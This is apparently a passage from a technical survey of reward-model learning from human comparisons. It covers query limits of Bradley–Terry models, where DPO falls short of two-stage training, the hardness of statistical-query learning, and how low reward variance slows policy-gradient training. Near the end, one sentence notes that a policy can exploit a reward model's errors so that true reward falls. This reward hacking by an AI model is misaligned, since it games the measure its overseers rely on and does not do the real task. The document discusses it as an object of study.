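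This estimates the importance of every situation with an error of at most 2/k times the largest importance. With n = 1,000 and k = 16, it takes about 5,000 questions. Apart from the usual sampling error, the chosen rule falls short of the best one by at most a small multiple of 1/k, times the share of sampled situations that the best rule gets wrong. This extra loss is zero when the class contains a rule that is right everywhere, so not knowing the utilities matters only under misspecification.

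No method can improve on the 1/k rate in general. With k = 10, the finest unequal test compares five copies of one situation with four of another. This test cannot distinguish a situation that is 94% as important as the other from one that is 98% as important, although the best rule may depend on which is true.

Longer questions are also harder to answer, and Bhatia and colleagues point out that answers may become noisier or more biased as k grows. If people answer wrongly 40% of the time, the learner has to repeat each question at least 25 times.

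Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a similar result for language models. No algorithm given only which response is better can select the most preferred model from every possible set of feasible models. In their example, one model prevents a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while another makes small improvements worth 0.2 each on two prompts, so counting wins favors the second model.

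In principle, the Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by inferring the size of an improvement from how consistently people prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum object that people may reject a response almost every time whether it contains an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair of responses, which does not show how consistent the choice would be.

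They therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. Naming an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than making an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error 56% lower than a model trained on comparisons alone. Some advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had trained on amounts. They also report that training on the amounts improved results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

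### Training without a separate reward model

A *policy* is a system that produces outputs, such as a language model, and π(y) is the probability that it produces y. Two-stage training first fits a reward model r and then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π_ref is the policy before this training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. If the policy class contains every possible distribution, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

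r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula to skip the reward model. It substitutes the policy's *implicit reward*, β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), for r(y) in the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible outputs, so the true reward is usually outside this set.

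Gopalan and colleagues show that the projection can make a policy worse than before training. Their example has three responses, D, E and F, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so raising the implicit reward of D always lowers that of E.

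If nearly all comparisons are between D and F, DPO matches the 73% preference for D by setting θ close to 1/β. This makes D more likely and E, the best response, less likely. For β = 10, the average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model would set θ to about −0.05 and raise the average to about 2.02.

The example uses unlimited clean data and exact optimization, but the reversal requires some pairs to be compared much more often than others. If D–E and E–F pairs are equally common, it occurs only when D–F pairs make up more than about 65% of the data. With equal numbers of all three pairs, DPO moves the policy in the right direction.

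As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty restricts the corrections to changes in the reward that would not alter the policy found by two-stage training. In the example, this means that D and E must get the same correction. The true rewards then split exactly into two parts:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1).

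The policy fits the first part with θ = −0.5/β, which is −0.05 for β = 10 and matches the two-stage solution. In general, the two solutions agree when β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point.

They tested AuxDPO on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using the MMLU-Pro question set. Training on a different preference dataset raised accuracy from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO. When training and test questions came from the same set, accuracy was 47% with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO. These gains are consistent with the theory, but they did not measure how misspecified the policy was, and their main comparison does not include two-stage training.

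### When two-stage training does better

The comparison between DPO and two-stage training depends on which class is misspecified. Shi and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry choices, unlimited data and exact optimization, and judge each policy by its average true reward minus the β penalty.

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the best policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
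| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Equal if both classes express the same rewards; otherwise either can be better |

The second and third rows follow from what each method has to represent. Two-stage training with the right reward finds the best policy in its class by definition. DPO with a rich enough policy class can fit the preferences exactly without a reward model.

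One construction shows that both gaps can be large. Two responses have a reward of 12 and a third has a reward of 0, β is 1, and all three are equally likely at the start. The third response's features are halfway between those of the other two. If the policy can only reweight responses through these features, DPO stays at its starting point, with a value of 8, because the comparisons that favor one good response cancel those that favor the other. Two-stage training identifies the third response as bad and makes it less likely by favoring one of the good ones. Under the construction's limit on the policy, this gives a value of about 9.9.

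When the reward model is restricted instead, the fitted reward is the same for all three responses, and two-stage training stays at 8. DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches the optimum of about 11.6.

*Online DPO*, which collects new comparisons between outputs of the current policy, sometimes helps because it changes the weights in the projection. If the rewards are 24, 12 and 0 and both classes have the same restriction, ordinary DPO and two-stage training reach a value of about 15.6, while online DPO reaches 20.3. As the policy shifts towards the best response, comparisons involving that response become more common and push the policy further that way. But when the two good responses are tied, as in the first construction, even a sampling scheme designed for online DPO leaves the policy where it started.

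Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and restricted the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when only the policy was restricted. It did worse when the reward model was restricted, whether or not the policy was too. The models are small, and part of the restricted reward model's error may be estimation error from its finite dataset.

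In practice, either the reward model class or the policy class can be the weaker one. Developers have used reward models much smaller than the policy, such as a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy. But Shi and colleagues argue that a policy has a harder function to learn than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only scores a finished response, whereas the best policy must account at every token for how the rest of the response is likely to turn out.

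This difference can also affect how much data each method needs when neither class is misspecified. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on only k of d features, but the policy that DPO has to learn depends on all of them. With n comparisons, DPO's squared error in reward differences is at least of order d/n. A reward model can reach about k·log(d)/n, which is roughly 100 times smaller for d = 10,000 and k = 10, but only with a method that searches over sets of k features. For the computationally efficient alternative, they guarantee only an error of order √(k·log(d)/n). Their lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least about d², where this guarantee is no better than d/n. The theorem therefore does not prove an advantage for efficient reward learning. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, however, reward models learned more accurately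 than DPO as the data became scarcer.

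## Which computational limits carry over to reward models?

For a single neuron, the gap between gradient descent and better methods carries over to reward models that learn from numerical ratings, if the model and data meet the theorem's assumptions. It does not carry over to models that learn from binary comparisons, because a comparison has no magnitude for an algorithm to threshold. Finding the linear reward that agrees with the most comparisons is also hard, but this limit applies to every efficient algorithm, not just gradient descent.

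| Learning problem | What carries over | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, one rarely active ReLU neuron, squared error | Gradient descent fails where another method succeeds | Theorem, for Gaussian features |
| Comparisons, known distribution of pairs | No gap between correlational and general queries | Theorem |
| Comparisons, reward equal to a hidden parity | Gradient descent fails | Short derivation |
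| Linear reward, log loss | No obstacle | Theorem |
| Linear reward, fewest disagreements | Hard for all efficient algorithms | Short derivation from theorems |
| Large pretrained network, human labels | Unknown | Conjecture |

### The Bradley–Terry gradient

Let y be 1 if a person prefers output a to output b, and 0 otherwise. Write D = r(a) − r(b) for the difference in scores and s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that the model predicts y = 1 with probability s(D). The log loss on one comparison is

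−y·log s(D) − (1 − y)·log(1 − s(D)) = log(1 + e^D) − y·D.

Training a reward model is therefore logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* puts it. Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters and averaging over comparisons gives

∇L = E[s(D)·∇D] − E[y·∇D].

The first average contains no labels. The second is a correlational query for each parameter, because ∇D depends only on the two outputs and the current weights. This holds for any reward model, including a deep network, regardless of how people choose.

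The gradient depends on the labels only through p(a,b), the share of people who prefer a to b. If half the raters prefer a 88% of the time and the other half prefer b 88% of the time, the gradient is the same as if everyone were indifferent. If each label comes from a different, anonymous rater, the data don't contain enough information for any method to distinguish these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of at least three responses.

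### Numerical ratings

Suppose instead that people rate each output with a number, and the reward model is a single ReLU neuron on a fixed list of features, fitted by squared error. This is the single-neuron regression problem, so its theorems apply directly. If the features are standard Gaussian and the bias may be very negative, no efficient correlational method can guarantee a loss within a constant factor of the best neuron's, but Guo and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm can. A score for severe harm might resemble a neuron with a very negative bias, since it should be zero for almost all outputs and positive for a few.

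Actual reward models are usually transformers with an added output layer that turns the final token's representation into one number, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If that layer is linear and the rest of the network is frozen, the squared error is convex in the layer's weights, so gradient descent finds the weights with the lowest error, whatever the labels are.

Guo and Vijayaraghavan's theorem also allows labels that human raters would rarely produce. In their one-dimensional example with a bias of −5, multiplying everything by 10 makes the neuron typically output about 2 points when it is active. The misleading part of the labels is then an error of about 0.00009 points on half of all inputs. If ratings are whole numbers, any error on an input where the neuron outputs zero is at least one point, so the same total loss allows such errors on only about four inputs in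 a billion. Even if these errors fell on the most extreme inputs, they would contribute less than 1% as much to the correlation as the neuron does, which is too little to reverse the correlation's sign. This derivation covers one query in one example and does not show that whole-number ratings are always easy to learn from.

A developer can also avoid the correlational restriction by training the model to predict a probability q_j for each level j of the rating scale. If the model computes these probabilities from scores z_j, with q_j proportional to exp(z_j), the gradient of the log loss is

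E[Σ_j (q_j − 1{y = j})·∇z_j].

The labels now enter through averages of 1{y = j}·g(x), which are not linear in y when there are more than two rating levels. These averages can threshold the ratings, so the correlational lower bound no longer applies. It is only a conjecture that gradient descent on this loss would find a rarely active neuron.

### Binary comparisons

Guo and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm finds the neuron's direction by keeping only the inputs with large labels. Comparison labels are either 0 or 1, so thresholding them either changes nothing or removes all their information.

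Bshouty and Feldman split any statistical query into a label-free part and a correlational part. According to *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010), the tolerances of the two parts add, so estimating each part to within 0.005 gives an answer accurate to within 0.01. A reward model's input is a prompt with two outputs, and developers can usually generate more of these without asking anyone to judge them. About 40,000 unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate the label-free part to within 0.005.

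The gap that Diakonikolas and colleagues found for disjunctions does not carry over either, because it exists only when the learner has no access to the label-free averages. However, the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent on a given reward model succeeds whenever some statistical-query method does, because a training run makes only the queries that its current weights produce.

Limits on all statistical queries do carry over. Suppose that each output has d features, each +1 or −1 at random, and that its true reward is the parity χ_S of an unknown set S of features. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer a to b with probability

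1/2 + 0.19·(χ_S(a) − χ_S(b)),

which is 88%, 50% or 12%. The differences χ_S(a) − χ_S(b) for different sets S are uncorrelated, so the counting argument for parities still works. At a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out fewer than 73,000 sets, compared with up to a million when the labels are the parities themselves. For d = 100 there are about 10³⁰ sets. Gradient descent with slightly noisy population gradients therefore fails for every reward-model architecture.

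Gaussian elimination can find S if 100 people judge each pair. Their votes show which of the three probabilities applies, which gives at least one linear equation about S, and 110 pairs are enough to find S with a probability of about 99%. The extra votes do not help gradient descent in the same way, because they leave the population gradient unchanged. So comparisons can produce a gap between gradient descent and other methods, although this derivation uses a very artificial reward.

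### Linear rewards and halfspaces

A linear reward has the form r(a) = ⟨w,φ(a)⟩, where φ(a) is a known list of features and w is the weight vector to learn. With x = φ(a) − φ(b), the score difference is ⟨w,x⟩. The matrix of second derivatives of the log loss is E[s(1 − s)·x·xᵀ], where s means s(⟨w,x⟩). This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss is convex and gradient descent gets as close as desired to its minimum.

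The minimum can still be a poor answer to a different question, namely which reward agrees with the most comparisons. Suppose the only feature is length in sentences. In 90% of pairs, one response is one sentence longer and people prefer it. In the other 10%, one response is 20 sentences longer and people prefer the shorter one. Any positive weight agrees with 90% of the comparisons. But at w = 0 the derivative of the log loss is

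½·(0.1·20 − 0.9·1) = 0.55,

so training makes the weight negative. It ends near −0.06, where the reward agrees with only 10% of the comparisons. Long pairs count for more because the log loss of a wrong prediction grows with the score difference.

The log-loss minimizer here gets a share 1 − OPT of comparisons wrong, where OPT is the smallest share that any linear reward gets wrong. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, credit this worst case to earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues. Other convex losses do not remove the problem. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) shows that the hinge loss gives essentially the best guarantee of any convex loss relative to a predictor that is right by a clear margin on most examples.

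Better results are possible when the feature differences are well spread out. *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (2020) proves that gradient descent on the log loss gets an error of about √OPT in this case. Ji and colleagues proved that the exact minimizer of this loss cannot do better in general. In their construction, the best linear reward is wrong only on a few comparisons with large feature differences. Large weights would make the loss on these mistakes very large, so the minimizer has moderate weights. With moderate weights, correctly labeled comparisons near the boundary still affect the loss, and they tilt the boundary by an angle proportional to √OPT.

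The proven lower bound on the error is √OPT/(60π), which exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%, so the theorem describes a trend and does not show a large excess error at realistic error rates. Ji and colleagues also showed that a second round of stochastic gradient descent, started from the first solution and using a form of hinge loss, reduces the error to about OPT·log(1/OPT). The remedy is therefore to change the loss, which can be done while still using gradient methods.

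Getting within a small ε of OPT is much harder. A linear reward is wrong about a comparison exactly when a halfspace with its boundary through the origin misclassifies x, so minimizing disagreements is agnostic halfspace learning on feature differences. To transfer the hardness results, one also has to turn any halfspace problem into comparisons. For Gaussian inputs this takes two steps:

1. For each labeled point x, draw an independent standard Gaussian vector z, and set φ(a) = (x + z)/2 and φ(b) = (z − x)/2. The two feature vectors are then independent Gaussians whose difference is x.
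2. Swap a and b half the time, and reverse the label with them. This makes the preferences independent of the order of the outputs, and it does not change how often any linear reward is wrong.

A learner that nearly minimizes disagreements would therefore solve the halfspace problem, even if the features of the two responses are independent and Gaussian. Under the usual cryptographic assumption, this, together with Huang and Juba's theorem on centered halfspaces, implies that no such learner is efficient when ε is small enough. If the features can have any distribution, even doing slightly better than guessing is hard.

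### Predicting how often people agree

Gradient descent does achieve a constant factor if success means predicting the choice probabilities p(a,b). Consider only weight vectors for which every score difference lies between −B and B. Let v be the one that predicts the probabilities with the smallest mean squared error, M, and let w be the one with the smallest log loss. Write s_w and s_v for their predictions. Because the log loss is convex and w minimizes it,

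E[(s_w − s_v)·⟨w − v,x⟩] ≤ E[(p − s_v)·⟨w − v,x⟩].

Call the left side A. On this range the slope of s lies between m = s(B)(1 − s(B)) and 1/4, so E[⟨w − v,x⟩²] is at most A/m and E[(s_w − s_v)²] is at most A/4. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the right side by √(M·A/m), and therefore A ≤ M/m. The mean squared error of w is then at most

(1 + 1/(2√m))²·M.

The factor is about 6.5 for B = 2 and 51 for B = 5. This derivation works for any distribution of pairs and any preferences, including cyclic ones. It limits only the average error over the pairs that people compared.

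### Learning a true linear utility

In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study the realizable case, in which a linear utility with m features determines people's answers, apart from noise. They define efficient learning by the number of comparisons it needs, not by computing time. They separate the goal of predicting which output has the higher utility from the goal of recovering the weights.

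Without noise, about m/ε comparisons are enough to predict all but a fraction ε of new ones, and linear programming can find suitable weights. With Bradley–Terry noise, no learner can do this efficiently for every distribution of pairs, because the pairs may be nearly tied, and each answer then gives too little information. At a score difference of 0.001, people prefer the better output 50.025% of the time, and it takes about 11 million answers for the majority to be right with 95% probability. If the features are well spread out, near-ties are rare and a polynomial number of comparisons is enough.

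Noise can make it easier to recover the weights. Suppose that no weight is negative and that one output in each pair is better on every feature. Every permitted weight vector then predicts the same noise-free answers, so those answers provide no information about the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of people who prefer the better output depends on how much better it is. Maximum likelihood then recovers the weights from n comparisons with an error proportional to √(m/n), provided the feature differences vary in every direction.

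A learner that can choose the pairs can recover the weights by binary search, one dimension at a time. For m = 100 and an error of 0.01, this takes roughly 900 noise-free answers. With Bradley–Terry noise, the learner has to repeat questions and take majority votes, and some questions may need around 16 million repetitions. The learner also needs outputs with exactly the right features, which may be difficult to write. All these theorems assume a true linear utility, so they do not apply when the reward is misspecified.

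### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

The features inside a transformer are not standard Gaussian. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions "massive activations", which are much larger than the other activations in the same network. Developers can shift and rescale features to have mean zero and variance one, but this does not make them Gaussian, so neither the lower bound for a rarely active neuron nor the algorithm that overcomes it automatically applies to them.

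Human errors also differ from the errors in the proofs. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes cyclic preferences to people weighing different attributes in different comparisons. Such errors are systematic, so they do not average out as benign noise would. But the lower-bound proofs use errors designed to hide the target from every correlational query, and it is a conjecture that human errors come close to doing this.

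A larger network does not make the hard labels learnable, but some setting of its weights may fit real data much better than any single neuron can. If so, matching the best single neuron is too low a target, and the lack of a guarantee of reaching it matters less.

Statistical-query bounds require many possible targets, so they may not apply after pretraining. If pretraining has narrowed the plausible rewards to a million candidates, a learner can test them one by one. Pretrained features may also include the direction that a gradient method could not otherwise find. Whether pretraining does either for human preferences is also conjecture. Abbe and colleagues showed that, even without pretraining, stochastic gradient descent on specially built networks can outperform statistical-query algorithms when batches are small and gradients are precise.

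A reward model's poor fit is not evidence of a computational limit. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on comparisons labeled by another reward model, so inconsistent human labeling was not a source of error. The five models still correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of outputs from the language model they were meant to train. The cause could be the model class, the data or the optimization, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between them.

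### Long responses

For sequence models, Rohatgi and colleagues found that the approximation factor of the log loss can grow with the number of tokens H. A comparison has a single binary outcome, so a linear Bradley–Terry model is a special case of their autoregressive linear model with H = 1, and the factor doesn't grow with the length of the two responses. Their hardness theorem doesn't apply either, because its proof needs many tokens for each context. Both conclusions come from short derivations.

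The sequence-model result is more relevant to the language model than to the reward model, because developers usually train the language model to imitate good responses, with a next-token loss, before they use a reward model. Direct preference optimization also adds up log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, but its loss is not a sum of separate losses for each token. Its errors may grow with length in a similar way, but this is a conjecture.

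### Accurate rewards and flat objectives

Even a reward model that ranks every output correctly can make the next stage of training very slow. In that stage, *policy gradient* methods adjust the policy to raise its expected score. Consider a simplified policy with one parameter θ_y for each output y, where the probability π(y) is proportional to exp(θ_y). The derivative of the expected score with respect to θ_y is

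π(y)·(r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average score. This is small if y is unlikely or if its score is close to average. The squared length of the whole gradient is at most the variance of r(y) over the policy's outputs, which Razin and colleagues call the *reward variance*.

Suppose outputs A, B and C have true rewards 0, 0.9 and 1. The policy produces A and B about half the time each, and C once in a million times. A reward model that scores them 0, 0.01 and 1 ranks them correctly. But the derivative of expected reward with respect to B's logit is 0.0025, compared with 0.225 under the true reward, so training initially shifts from A to B about 90 times more slowly. Rescaling the scores to a range of 0 to 1 doesn't help, because the scores for A and C already span that range.

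Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance also slows training for general autoregressive policies. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this lower bound 10 times larger. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. For the simplified policy, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly but gives one good output a high score.

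This limit applies to a particular gradient method starting from a particular policy. *Best-of-N sampling* can avoid it using the same scores. It generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, so it uses only their ranking. In the example, choosing the higher-scoring of two outputs gives B about 75% of the time without any training.

Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used an existing reward model as the true reward. They compared the five trained reward models with a version of the true reward that kept its ranking of outputs but gave them scores that were closer together.

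| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own outputs | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained only on outputs from an existing dataset | 0.31 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True ranking with low variance | 0.11 | 100% |

The low-variance version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models. One trained reward model worked better than the true reward for the first couple of epochs. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, but these figures come from only a handful of reward models. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because the true reward can start to fall as the policy exploits the reward model's errors.

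The choice of comparisons also affects the speed of later training, since comparing the policy's own outputs doubled the reward variance in the trained models. The same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with publicly available reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model.

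A policy that acts in the world can also make mistakes that it cannot undo, and a bound on average error offers little protection against these. *Regret* is the total reward lost compared with the best policy. AISI asks for an algorithm whose regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than time, even if some states are irreversible traps and the true environment lies outside the learner's hypothesis class. It knows of no earlier work on this question. AISI also asks for the exact conditions under which a learned reward model is calibrated to a hidden true reward when the learner's prior is misspecified.
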